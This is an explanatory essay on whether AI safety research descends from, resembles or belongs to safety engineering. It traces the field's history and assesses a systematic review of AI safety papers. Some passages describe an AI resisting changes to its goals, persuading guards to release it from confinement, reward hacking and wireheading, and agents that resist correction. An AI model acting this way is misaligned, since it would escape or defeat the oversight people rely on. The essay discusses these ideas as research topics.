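# Is AI Safety a Branch of Safety Engineering?

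## Safety engineering, AI safety and the four claims about how they are related

Safety engineering is the practice of finding the ways a system could cause harm and eliminating or reducing them. Safety engineers work on aircraft, chemical plants, nuclear reactors, weapons and the software that runs them, and most of their methods date from the decades after the Second World War. AI safety is research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. It is a much younger field, and many of its researchers came from computer science or philosophy.

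Some authors hold that AI safety is, or ought to be, a branch of safety engineering. Others reply that the two fields have different aims and need different methods. They disagree partly because the first view can mean at least four things: that AI safety grew out of safety engineering, that the two fields are alike, that safety engineers have methods worth borrowing, or that AI safety belongs to their discipline.

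### How safety engineers work

Industries use different procedures but do the work in much the same order. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a standard that engineers usually call MIL-STD-882E, sets out one explicit version in eight steps. A chemical reactor in England can illustrate this order. *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* (2003), by the American engineer Nancy Leveson, describes how a computer controlled both the flow of catalyst into the reactor and the water that cooled the reaction.

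The engineers first describe the system. The Department of Defense's definition of a system includes people, data and services as well as hardware and software, all serving a stated function in a stated environment. The description of the reactor therefore includes its operators and maintenance crew along with its valves.

Next, engineers look for hazards, which are conditions that can lead to harm. For example, having catalyst in the vessel without enough cooling water is a hazard, and the accident is the leak or explosion that might follow. Engineers search the hardware, the software, the interfaces between them and the work of the people in charge, and they read the accident records of similar plants.

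Engineers then estimate the risk of each hazard, which combines how bad the accident would be with how likely it is. The Department of Defense uses four grades of severity. The worst, "catastrophic", covers any death, permanent total disability, significant and irreversible environmental damage, or a loss of at least $10 million. Likelihood runs from "frequent" down to "improbable" (generally less than one in a million) and "eliminated". A matrix gives the level of risk for each combination of severity and likelihood. If a release from the reactor could kill someone, and engineers think it likely to happen sometime in the plant's life, the risk is "high". If they think it unlikely but possible, the risk is "serious". Numerical estimates are better than these verbal grades, but engineers usually don't have them early in a design.

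The next step is to reduce the risk, and the standard ranks the ways to do this. The best is a design that removes the hazard, such as one using a different reaction that never runs hot. If that isn't possible, engineers change the design to make the accident less likely or less severe, for example so that the catalyst valve cannot open before the water valve. The next options are devices such as a relief valve, then alarms, and finally signs, procedures, training and protective clothing. Engineers should avoid relying on that last group alone where someone could die, and they cannot grade a hazard "eliminated" on the basis of training or warnings.

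Leveson cites an estimate that engineers make 70 to 90 percent of safety-related design decisions early in a project. Once the plant is built, they can often do little more than add protective equipment, which usually costs more and works less well than designing for safety from the start.

Some risk nearly always remains. The engineers check by test or analysis that each measure works, and record the remaining risk in a log that tracks every hazard. Someone with the authority to accept that risk then decides whether to do so before anyone works near the reactor. The log stays open afterwards. AcqNotes, a reference site on American defence purchasing, reproduces the standard's final step, which requires the responsible office to keep watching for changes in users, hardware, software, missions and accident data for as long as the system exists.

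### Why a reliable system can be unsafe

Failure and reliability are both defined without reference to harm, so a reliable system is not necessarily a safe one. A component fails when it can no longer perform its required function, or can't perform it within its specified limits. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) takes this definition from an international engineering standard. Reliability is the probability that a component or system performs its specified function.

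The accident at the English reactor shows why that matters. The programmers had been told that if a fault occurred in the plant, the computer should leave all the controls as they were and sound an alarm. When the computer received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil, it did so. It happened to have just added catalyst and had only begun to increase the flow of cooling water, so the flow stayed low. The reactor overheated, the relief valve lifted, and the contents were released into the atmosphere. Every component had worked as specified, as Leveson points out, so a more dependable computer would have done the same thing.

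The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) collects several other such cases. In one, a US Navy pilot on a planned test aimed at the aircraft in front, as instructed, and tried to fire a dummy missile. An antenna was in the way, so the software launched a better-placed missile instead, which was live. Apparently no one involved knew the software could do this.

Extra reliability can even reduce safety. A stronger tank bursts less often, but Leveson warns that if it does rupture, it may create new explosion hazards.

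An unreliable system can still be safe. If the reactor's shutdown system safely stopped the reaction at every odd sensor reading, the plant might stop three times a week. It would be unreliable, but the people who live nearby would have little to fear from it. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) gives an example involving AI. Airlines can tolerate weather models that are sometimes wrong, because real-time measurements correct the forecasts and pilots train for sudden changes in the weather.

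How much safety differs from reliability depends on the machine. A reactor can usually be put into a safe state. An aircraft in flight often has no such state, so its safety depends largely on reliable engines. Leveson grants that commercial aviation has succeeded with an approach built on reliability, in which engineers give each component a target failure rate and modify designs after accidents. She attributes this partly to airliners changing slowly, so that old lessons still apply to new models. Aircraft with newer technology, such as computerised flight controls, had more accidents, and different kinds of accidents, when they were introduced.

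### System safety, safety science and three methods

Engineers working on ballistic missiles could not make changes slowly. Within 18 months of the American Atlas F fleet becoming operational, four of its 71 missiles blew up in their silos. Leveson quotes an Air Force manual's account of one accident, in which the designers had built the counterweights of a silo's lift to raise a fuelled missile for firing. They had not considered that after a test the missile would have to come back down with its fuel still on board, and it fell the last five feet.

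System safety came out of these missile programmes. It is the branch of safety engineering that treats safety as a property of a whole system, including its people and organisations. Its practitioners try to anticipate accidents before the first one happens, paying particular attention to how the parts of a system affect one another. The Air Force published the first specification for it in 1962.

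Safety science is wider than safety engineering. It is the study of how accidents happen and how people can prevent them, and much of it is not engineering. *Safety science new scope* (Boustras, Grote and colleagues, 2020) sets out what the journal *Safety Science* accepts, including work on human behaviour at work, the management of organisations, economics and law. Sidney Dekker's *The Science of Safety* (2019) covers the subject decade by decade, and system safety is one of its ten entries, alongside theories of accident-prone workers, safety culture and organisations that avoid disaster unusually well. Dekker regards safety as a social science whose basis is still "preliminary and flawed". Practitioners also disagree about the field's foundations, and *Safety science, a founding fathers’ retrospection* (Stoop, de Kroes and Hale, 2017) was a reply to colleagues who had questioned whether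 it was a proper scientific discipline.

So anyone who places AI safety in this family of fields has to say which field they mean, because a claim that holds for system safety may not hold for the reliability of aircraft parts or for research on safety culture.

Three methods come up repeatedly in discussions of AI. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list how each component can fail and trace the consequences. Engineers using it on the English reactor would have identified the risk of a stuck water valve but probably missed the accident that happened. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Leveson and Thomas teach in their handbook, treats accidents as failures of control. Its users look for commands that are dangerous in some circumstances even when nothing has broken, such as "hold the water flow where it is". A safety case is a structured argument, backed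 by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting.

### AI safety and alignment

AI safety researchers do quite different kinds of work. Some test whether small, deliberate changes to an input can make a model misbehave. Others try to work out what goes on inside a model, measure whether it has dangerous abilities, or write proposals for regulation. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) find no consensus on what makes research count as AI safety. Some people include work on bias and privacy, while others, who mainly have catastrophes from future systems in mind, treat it as marginal or exclude it.

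Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its designers or users intend. Many researchers regard it as the central problem in AI safety. Khlaaf does not count it as safety, because she considers an intended goal a requirement, and a system can meet its requirements and still hurt people. In her example, a self-driving car has a requirement to get into the right lane before a turn. It also has a *safety* requirement not to cross a lane boundary if doing so would force others on the road to brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared.

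An alignment researcher might reply that the English reactor had an alignment problem, because the computer did what its programmers had written and not what anyone at the plant wanted. Safety engineers and alignment researchers describe the same accident in different terms, which makes it hard to tell when they disagree about more than terminology.

### The four claims

The claim of descent is that AI safety research came from safety engineering and safety science. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025), a review of 383 papers, refers to the field's "historical roots in systems engineering and safety practices". *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) instead traces AI safety to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about the danger that a superintelligent machine might end human life.

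The claim of likeness is that the two fields now study the same kinds of problem in similar ways. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh make this claim too, and call AI safety research "a natural extension of traditional technological safety practices".

The claim of usefulness is that the methods and lessons of safety engineering would reduce harm from AI. Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) argue along these lines in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, which identifies what went wrong inside the organisations behind the *Challenger* explosion, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and looks for the same patterns in AI development. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) also draws on safety research, in this case studies of nuclear plants and air traffic control centres whose staff are constantly preoccupied with failure.

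The claim of membership is that AI safety is, or should be organised as, a part of safety engineering. Harding and Kirk-Giannini distinguish it from the claim of usefulness, noting that some authors only want AI developers to apply the lessons of safety engineering. Membership is the stronger view, on which research belongs to AI safety to the extent that it applies safety engineering's methods to AI.

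Each of these claims can be true while another is false, though they are easy to confuse. Descent does not guarantee usefulness. Chemistry grew partly out of alchemy, but chemists do not turn to alchemy for help today. A field can also be useful to another without being its ancestor or parent field. Surgeons borrowed the checklist from aviation, but surgery did not descend from aviation and is not a branch of it. Likeness does not guarantee usefulness either. People who study hardware and people who study software both want to know how machines go wrong, but Khlaaf points out that FMEA relies on measured rates of random breakdown, while software fails because of errors in its design. Finally, two fields can both belong to safety engineering without either descending from the other. Leveson traces safety work in the chemical industry to the needs of insurers, and system safety to the missile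 programmes.

The same goes for AI. Even if Bostrom and Yudkowsky did start the field of AI safety, an AI company could still learn something from *Challenger*. And even if the founders had all been safety engineers, their methods might still fail on a machine-learning model because, as Khlaaf puts it, the design determines only how the model learns, not what it learns.

Whether AI safety belongs to safety engineering is also partly a matter of choice. Harding and Kirk-Giannini observe that the boundaries of a discipline affect what researchers read, whom they work with and which of them the public treats as experts. Someone who says that AI safety *should* be part of safety engineering is making a recommendation, and has to show that it would work better than the alternatives.

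| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Descent | Early AI safety papers, research agendas and founders' recollections that cite safety engineers or take over their concepts |
| Likeness | A fair sample of research from both fields with the same problems, assumptions and methods |
| Usefulness | Trials in which safety engineering methods find or prevent harms from AI that other methods miss; accidents that established safety practice would have prevented |
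| Membership | Overlap in the central work of both fields, together with reasons to expect that shared training, standards and institutions would reduce harm more than separate ones |

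## What historical documents show about where AI safety research came from

Dated documents can show whether AI safety research came out of safety engineering. If it did, early AI safety researchers should have cited safety engineers and used or adapted their methods. People or institutions should also have moved from safety engineering into AI safety.

None of these tests is conclusive alone. Researchers sometimes pick up an idea without citing its source, and people with similar problems can invent the same method independently. But if the founders of a field fail all three, the field probably came from somewhere else.

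The documents trace AI safety research back to two groups of authors. Engineers who put software into dangerous machinery worried that the software would hurt people, while mathematicians and philosophers worried about machines more intelligent than their makers.

### Software in dangerous machinery

System safety engineers took up software when computers began to control the missiles, aircraft and chemical plants they already worked on. The best-known software accidents of the 1980s involved the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Several of them died. Earlier models had hardware interlocks, which physically stopped the beam from firing in a dangerous state, but the manufacturer dropped them and relied on software. In an investigation published in 1993, Leveson and Clark Turner blamed the accidents on programming errors and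 also on the missing interlocks, the manufacturer's confidence in its software and its poor follow-up of the first reports of injury.

A few people were writing about "safe AI" in an engineering sense well before most of today's AI safety organisations existed. In 1995 the engineer M. G. Rodd published the paper *Safe AI – Is This Possible?*, and in 2000 John Fox and Subrata Das published *Safe and Sound*, a book on AI in hazardous applications, especially medicine. If the founders of today's organisations had started from this work, it would be easy to show that AI safety research came from safety engineering.

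Computer scientists were meanwhile trying to prove that software agents would behave properly. Diana Gordon published *Well-Behaved Borgs, Bolos, and Berserkers* at a machine-learning conference in 1998. In 2006, under the name Diana Spears, she wrote a chapter on assuring the behaviour of adaptive agents for a NASA series on systems and software engineering. Her field was formal methods, in which researchers prove mathematically that a program has some property. Engineers use such proofs on critical software, so the field overlaps with safety engineering, but a proof about a program does not show how a whole plant or aircraft could hurt someone.

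### Machines beyond human control

The other group goes back at least to Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. In 1960 he warned that people who start a machine they cannot interrupt should be sure they have given it the purpose they really want. Five years later the statistician I. J. Good argued that an "ultraintelligent" machine would be better than people at designing machines, so it could design one better than itself, and so on. He called this an "intelligence explosion". *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) traces the idea to papers Good published between 1959 and 1970.

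In the early 2000s, Yudkowsky began working on what he called "Friendly AI", a machine that has goals good for humanity and keeps them while it improves itself. He worked at the Singularity Institute, which he had helped found and which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Bostrom ran the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and published *Superintelligence* in 2014.

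Early AI safety researchers had no plant to inspect or accident reports to read because the machine they were worried about did not exist, so they reasoned about what any very capable agent would do. Whatever its goal, it would do better with more resources, and humans need those resources too. It would also resist having its goal changed. Bostrom and Yudkowsky illustrate this with Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he does not want people to die and knows he would probably kill some after taking it.

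Wiener complicates this history slightly. Control theory shaped his thinking and also Leveson's, since STPA treats accidents as failures of control. AI safety and safety engineering may therefore share an origin, but that would not make one a branch of the other.

### Yampolskiy's "AI safety engineering"

In October 2011, Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, presented a paper in Thessaloniki with "safety engineering" in its title. At first glance, the paper is the best evidence from the period that AI safety research grew out of safety engineering.

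In *Artificial intelligence safety engineering* (2011), Yampolskiy objected to machine ethics, the study of which moral rules to build into machines and whether machines should have rights. He proposed replacing it with "a new science of safety engineering" for artificial agents. He also challenged researchers to build systems that could prove themselves safe even while rewriting their own code.

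Yampolskiy meant "new" literally. His bibliography includes work on robot ethics, Asimov's laws of robotics and avatar face recognition, as well as the Unabomber's manifesto, but nothing on hazard analysis or system safety. At the same conference, he drew on philosophy, mathematics, economics, computer science and robotics to review proposals for preventing a superintelligent machine from lacking common sense (*What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?*, 2012).

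*Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence* (Roman Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox, 2013) expanded the 2011 paper. (Joshua Fox is not the John Fox of *Safe and Sound*.) It covers AI with roughly human ability or more and discusses two main ways to make it safe.

One proposal is to confine the AI to sealed hardware and ask it only "safe questions", whose answers people could have checked without its help. Suppose a scientist has thought of two possible cures for cancer, and each would take three years to test. She can ask the AI which one to test first. If it answers wrongly, humanity still gets the cure, three years later. Because she devised both cures herself, neither can be a trick by the AI to escape. Yampolskiy and Fox want each question to be checked first by "trained AI safety engineers", people who know the AI's design, its confinement and the latest work in machine ethics.

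A safety engineer at a chemical plant would recognise the idea of containment, but Yampolskiy and Fox treat it as a problem in computer security. They regard confinement as a stopgap and expect it to fail against a superintelligence, which could persuade any human guard to release it.

The other way is to give the AI safe goals from the start. They reject rules and constraints because a machine smarter than its makers could probably get round them. Their "grand challenge" is a safety mechanism that still works after thousands of generations of self-improvement. Ideally, each generation would produce a proof of its own safety for outsiders to check. They admit that this may be impossible because, in their summary of Löb's theorem, a consistent formal system cannot prove in general that it is sound, so an AI may be unable to prove that a successor is safe.

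This preference for safe goals over constraints looks like the ranking in the Department of Defense's standard, which puts removing a hazard above guarding against it. But Yampolskiy and Fox base the preference on an argument about how a superintelligence would behave, and do not cite any safety engineer for it. As models for governing research, they choose the boards that review experiments on human subjects and the Asilomar conference of the 1970s, where biologists agreed on limits to genetic engineering. They do not mention nuclear regulation or air accident investigation.

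The paper names Gordon's existing work as a start on AI safety engineering. That work connects the paper weakly to engineering at NASA, through formal methods.

There is little sign of people moving between the fields either. When MIRI interviewed Yampolskiy about his proposal, it listed his main interests as biometrics, digital forensics, pattern recognition, genetic algorithms, neural networks, AI and games. Fox was a research associate of the Singularity Institute, which circulated a version of the joint paper. Yampolskiy and Fox wanted to recruit decision theorists, neuroscientists and computer scientists, "among other specialists".

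Yampolskiy turned to security again in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016), which collected reported failures of AI systems and suggested borrowing ideas from cybersecurity experts. Safety engineers also collect past failures, so the two kinds of work had something in common. But the 2011 work did not draw on safety engineering, so the name "AI safety engineering" is poor evidence of where the research came from.

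### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

In June 2016, six researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which moved the discussion from superintelligence to the machine-learning systems people were then building. Harding and Kirk-Giannini credit it with setting the field's early technical agenda, so its intellectual origins matter more than those of most papers.

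*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) defines an accident as a case where a designer had an objective in mind but the system produced harmful and unexpected results. It describes five ways this can happen, using the example of an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

| Problem | What could go wrong with the robot | Where the authors looked for earlier work |
|---|---|---|
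| Negative side effects | It knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster | Writing on "low impact" agents, control theory, information theory |
| Reward hacking | It gets a reward for seeing no mess, so it shuts its eyes | Theories of agents that tamper with their own rewards, studies of online advertising, economics |
| Scalable oversight | It must tell rubbish from lost property, but cannot ask about every item | Machine learning from incomplete feedback |
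| Safe exploration | It tries out mopping techniques and puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet | Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error for reward), robotics, control theory |
| Distributional shift | It uses habits from one workplace in another where they are dangerous | Statistics, econometrics, machine learning |

The two groups described above contributed unequally to this list. Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute had raised an earlier version of the worry about side effects in an essay. Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's circle had already written about "wireheading", the most extreme form of reward hacking, in which an agent seizes control of its own reward signal. Amodei and colleagues found a large technical literature in machine learning and neighbouring subjects on safe exploration and distributional shift.

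They also list the communities they consider closest to their own. One is the "cyber-physical systems community", which studies the safety and security of computer systems that act on the physical world. They cite three of its papers and praise its "impressive and successful" proof that aircraft collision-avoidance software works correctly, but add that such proofs are often not feasible for modern machine learning. Another is the "futurist community", by which they mean Bostrom, Yudkowsky and their institutes. They cite eleven of its works but distinguish its research from their own, describing it as more philosophical.

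"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" has 170 references, none of them to Leveson, a method of hazard analysis or a safety standard. Amodei and colleagues remark at one point that accidents of their kind arise "in almost any engineering discipline", but the work they cite there is a blog post by Jacob Steinhardt, one of the six. The omission means more than it would in a short bibliography, because they surveyed widely and named related fields without including safety engineering as such.

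Amodei and colleagues did use some methods from engineering. For systems that learn by trial and error, they suggest reachability analysis, in which a control engineer works out which states a machine can get to and whether it can still return to safety from them. A small drone high above the ground can experiment freely, for example, because a person or another program has time to rescue it. They also discuss a robot helicopter with a fixed rule that makes it climb when it comes too close to the ground. They write that this works if the designers know in advance the few things that could go wrong, but they doubt that anyone could list every possible failure for an agent running a power grid. This is a serious challenge to some forms of hazard analysis, but they don't discuss how safety engineers search for hazards in large systems.

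*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* mostly thanks people who worked in machine learning, but its acknowledgements also suggest ties to circles concerned with superintelligence or human extinction. Those thanked include Jessica Taylor of MIRI and the philosopher Toby Ord, who later wrote *The Precipice*, a book about threats to humanity's survival. A grant from the Future of Life Institute, which works on large-scale risks from technology, supported Paul Christiano's share of the research.

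Someone trained in system safety might have drawn up a different list. Amodei and colleagues sort accidents by where the technical design went wrong, which leaves little room for operators, managers or regulators. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), published more than seven years after the original agenda, Raji and Dobbe matched three of the five problems with real cases and looked for what the technical categories left out.

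### Varshney's borrowing from safety engineering

Kush Varshney's *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (2016), published five months before *Concrete Problems*, passes the test of method much more clearly. Varshney took a general definition of safety and asked whether machine learning met it.

On this definition, making something safe means minimising both the risk and the epistemic uncertainty of outcomes bad enough to count as harm. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge. For example, someone betting on a die faces risk even if they know the die is fair, but if it may be loaded, they also face epistemic uncertainty because they don't know the odds.

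Varshney's complaint is that standard machine learning deals only with risk. In the usual method, a developer has *m* training examples, each with an input *x* and a correct answer *y*. The developer looks for the function *h* that makes the average error as small as possible:

R(h) = (1/m) × [L(h(x₁), y₁) + … + L(h(xₘ), yₘ)]

Here L measures how bad each wrong answer is. If there are enough training examples and the system will meet cases like them, a low R(h) is a good sign. But the formula doesn't represent uncertainty about whether future cases will be like the examples. A developer could get a very low R(h) and still know very little about what the system would do in an unfamiliar hospital or on an unfamiliar road.

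Varshney then took four general safety strategies that earlier authors had identified and looked for versions of each in machine learning. He and Homa Alemzadeh developed them in more detail in *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (2016).

Inherently safe design means excluding a hazard instead of controlling it. In machine learning, the hazard might be a model that relies on a quirk of its training data. Varshney and Alemzadeh recommend using only models that people can understand, or that capture real causes, so that a quirk is easier to spot or less likely to matter. They do not consider training an opaque model and explaining its decisions afterwards inherently safe, because the explanation is not the rule the model uses.

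Safety reserves are margins, like the extra strength engineers give a bridge. Varshney and Alemzadeh use θ for the uncertainty about how well the training data match the cases the system will handle. A developer can check that the model still performs acceptably when θ takes an unfavourable value.

A system with "safe fail" stays safe when it fails at its task. For example, a medical program might leave an uncertain scan unclassified and pass it to a doctor. Procedural safeguards are measures outside the core design, such as user training.

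Varshney took a definition of safety and four strategies for achieving it from earlier work on safety, which he credited. Both were fairly abstract. The strategies are categories of solutions and, unlike FMEA and STPA, do not include a method for finding the hazards of a particular system. His paper is good evidence that safety thinking had reached machine learning by 2016, but it does not show that AI safety research began with that thinking.

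### Who joined the field

Founding papers cannot show who joined the field later or what those newcomers read. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied how the community around AI safety forms and sustains itself. They examined four of its activities: community-building through web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions.

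Ahmed and colleagues conclude that several overlapping groups have merged into one community with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They describe three sets of ideas as "foundational" to it: effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good; longtermism, the view that the distant future deserves great moral weight; and the study of existential risk, which deals with threats to humanity's survival. They date the community's beginnings to the early 2000s, which fits the history of the Singularity Institute. Drawing on their study, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* adds that members rely heavily on trust and reputation, and that such a close community risks everyone thinking alike.

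In Overthink's interview *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed said that many of the community's members had studied computer science and engineering, statistics or mathematics, and some philosophy or physics. She said they tended to read the same books, including *Superintelligence* and *The Precipice*, and had their own charitable funders, non-profits, think tanks and polling organisations. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* likewise describes researchers worried about existential risk building an intellectual ecosystem outside the universities. On this evidence, the community founded its own institutions rather than inheriting them from safety engineering.

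Ahmed and her colleagues found the community they studied through grants from the FTX Future Fund, a charity that the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried financed until his company went bankrupt in 2022. The fund supported effective altruist and longtermist causes, so the study was bound to find people with those interests. The researchers also chose not to explore parallel communities in depth. An engineer who certifies self-driving car software might do AI safety work by any ordinary definition and never appear in the study.

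Ahmed and coauthors were not neutral observers either. They call many of the AI safety community's fears speculative, and they published the paper in a special issue of *First Monday* that was critical of the AI industry. But their account of where the community's ideas came from matches the bibliographies of people who shared those fears, so bias is a less likely explanation for it.

### Which parts of the field descend from safety engineering

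Research on aligning superintelligent or self-improving machines fails all three tests. Its founders cited mathematicians and philosophers, set up their own institutes and reasoned about idealised agents. The people who joined them mostly came from disciplines other than safety engineering.

Machine-learning research in the tradition of *Concrete Problems* has a slightly stronger link to safety engineering. Amodei and colleagues did not cite safety engineers as such, and no one seems to have moved from that field to write the paper. But they adapted reachability analysis and discussed formal proofs, which engineers use to keep aircraft safe. Those methods belong to control theory and computer science at least as much as to safety engineering, so they show a partial link in method at best.

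Varshney's work cites safety engineering and uses its methods, which didn't require researchers to move from one field to the other. The strongest case that AI safety research descends from safety engineering is work on AI in machines and services that were already dangerous, such as aircraft, industrial plants and medical equipment. Safety engineers worked in those industries before AI was introduced, and Rodd, Fox and Das were asking how to make AI safe in such settings before MIRI had published much.

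Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh are therefore right about part of the field when they present AI safety research as an extension of older work on the safety of technology. Their 2025 review cites work on aviation and system safety, but those citations cannot show what researchers were reading in 2005 or 2016. Harding and Kirk-Giannini call the idea that AI safety is a branch of safety engineering "increasingly popular". The documents suggest that, for alignment research at least, people drew that connection after the field existed.

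## What a systematic review of AI safety papers shows

A few dozen people wrote the founding documents of AI safety research, and they may not be typical of the much larger number who joined later. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh view AI safety as an extension of older safety work, and they based that view on a broader sample, the 383 papers in their review. The sample is reasonable evidence that AI safety and safety engineering overlap, but it can't show that one developed from the other.

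### The search

In a systematic review, researchers publish their rules for finding and selecting papers so that others can repeat the work. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh wanted to know which risks AI safety researchers address over the life of a system, from design to decommissioning, and which remedies they propose. They searched Web of Science and Scopus, two large databases of mainly peer-reviewed research, and ended the search on 1 November 2023.

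The search returned papers whose title, abstract or keywords contained a term for AI or machine learning; a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align"; and a word connected with some stage of a system's life, such as "design", "train", "operate" or "delete". The last requirement probably excluded few papers, because "model", "data" and "system" also counted.

The databases yielded 2,666 unique papers. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found another 117 by following references from 11 influential "seed" papers, mainly to catch preprints, which researchers post online without waiting for peer review. The seeds included *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Yampolskiy's 2016 list of AI failures, and one paper from a workshop at SAFECOMP, a conference on computer safety.

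They then read the titles and abstracts, followed by the full texts, and kept about one paper in seven. They dropped a paper if it was not mainly about AI, if its stated motivation did not include a clear need for safe AI, or if it was too specific to one application to offer wider lessons for AI safety.

### Eight types of risk

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted the papers by the risks they addressed, using categories adapted from the AI company DeepMind. The table lists the risks from most to least commonly addressed.

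| Type of risk | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Noise and outliers | Wrong labels or corrupted inputs lead a model astray |
| Lack of monitoring | People cannot see how a model reaches its decisions, or whether it violates someone's privacy |
| System misspecification | Developers misunderstand what the system is for, or retrain it too slowly when its purpose changes |
| Lack of control enforcement | An agent's goals differ from what people want |
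| Unsafe exploration | An agent tries something dangerous while learning |
| Adversarial attacks | Someone doctors the inputs or poisons the training data |
| Non-stationary distributions | Conditions change after training |
| Undesirable behaviour | An agent tampers with its own rewards, rewrites its code or resists correction |

The concerns of Bostrom, Yudkowsky and their colleagues mostly fall under "lack of control enforcement" and "undesirable behaviour", the rarest category. The few papers on human extinction are there too. Kasirzadeh (2025) estimated in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, an article about the review, that roughly two-thirds of the papers proposed or tested a concrete remedy. The most common remedies were algorithms that researchers had built and tested, such as classifiers that tolerate noisy data.

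The review's best-supported finding is that peer-reviewed AI safety research was not mostly about superintelligence, at least up to 2023.

### Four clusters and four older fields

The argument that AI safety resembles older safety work relies largely on an analysis of vocabulary. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh used a program that links two terms when both appear in the same title or abstract. They then matched each of the four resulting clusters of terms to an older field.

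The largest cluster contains terms about people, health, society, trust and accountability. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh compare it to aviation and medical safety, where the purpose is also to protect people. The fields do share this purpose, but that is weak evidence that AI safety is a branch of safety engineering, since firefighters and food inspectors protect people too.

Another cluster covers safe reinforcement learning, in which an agent must stay within set limits while it learns. The review matches it to control theory and systems engineering. This is the closest of the four matches, because researchers in both fields often use the same mathematics. For example, some of the papers use Lyapunov functions, which control engineers use to prove that a system will remain stable. But reinforcement learning shares a good deal of mathematics with control theory even outside safety research.

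Papers on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, form a third cluster. They deal with noise, outliers and accuracy, and Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh match them to reliability engineering. A safety engineer could accept the match and still object that reliability is not safety, as the English reactor showed. For example, one paper that Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh cite under "noise and outliers" is about software that picks out names in text. Making the software less sensitive to bad labels makes it more reliable, but it is hard to say what hazard this removes.

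The remaining cluster is about adversarial attacks, and its match is cybersecurity. That seems right, but it makes "technological safety" a very broad category. If the category includes medicine, control theory, reliability and computer security, almost any careful work on AI will resemble some field in it.

The comparison as a whole also has a problem, because Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sampled AI safety papers but no safety engineering papers. They didn't look at ordinary machine-learning papers either, which would have shown how much of the similarity is specific to safety. For instance, they compare AI researchers' simulations to flight simulators. They also compare the researchers' habit of testing and improving algorithms to the way safety engineers work, but most engineers test and improve things.

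A stricter comparison would count how many of the 383 papers do what safety engineers do and other engineers don't, such as identifying a system's hazards, grading their severity or recording the risk that remains. The review doesn't include this count, and hazard analysis is not one of its categories of remedy. Khlaaf wrote in 2023 that the AI community had done little to adapt techniques from system safety or software safety.

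Some of the papers, however, are clearly safety engineering. They include safety-case templates for machine-learning systems and a proposal to give AI "safety integrity levels", the grades engineers use for how dependable a safety function must be. So part of the field does resemble safety engineering, though it is unclear how large that part is. Harding and Kirk-Giannini resist defining AI safety as engineering, but they also accept that many of its technical areas can be seen as examples of engineering.

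### How the selection shaped the result

Some selection rules made AI safety look more like engineering than it may be. "Robust" is a standard word in statistics for methods that work despite bad data, so a search for it was bound to return many papers on noise and outliers. The review also left out LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two websites where alignment researchers publish and debate, and it included preprints only if they were found by starting from the seed papers.

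Another rule, which required papers to have lessons for AI safety in general, may have had the opposite effect and excluded some of the best evidence for Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's own view. Safety engineers usually analyse a particular machine in a particular setting, such as an infusion pump on a hospital ward, and a good study of that kind could easily fail this test.

The review is also old for such a fast-growing field. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* used a language model to classify every paper accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences from 2019 to 2026, except for one conference that had not yet taken place. It found 2,328 AI safety papers, about nine in ten of them from 2024 or later. Attacks on models were the largest topic from 2020 to 2022, but interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, overtook them in 2023. The classifiers put work on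 reliability in a separate category from AI safety, so they would probably have excluded many papers of the kinds that Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found most common.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge several of these limits. They describe the review as a snapshot, warn that it may miss important preprints, and say that a comprehensive study would include the forums. They also admit their labelling introduced some bias, which they think was minimal. They do not discuss the effect of searching for "robust" or of excluding papers about a single application.

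Their reasons for wanting a wider field are mainly practical. They argue that if people equate AI safety with preventing extinction, researchers with other motives may feel excluded, the public may misunderstand the work, and people who doubt the extinction scenarios may resist safety measures in general. Kasirzadeh adds that lawmakers could act on failures they can observe without first settling what a superintelligence would do. Neither author wants research on existential risk to stop.

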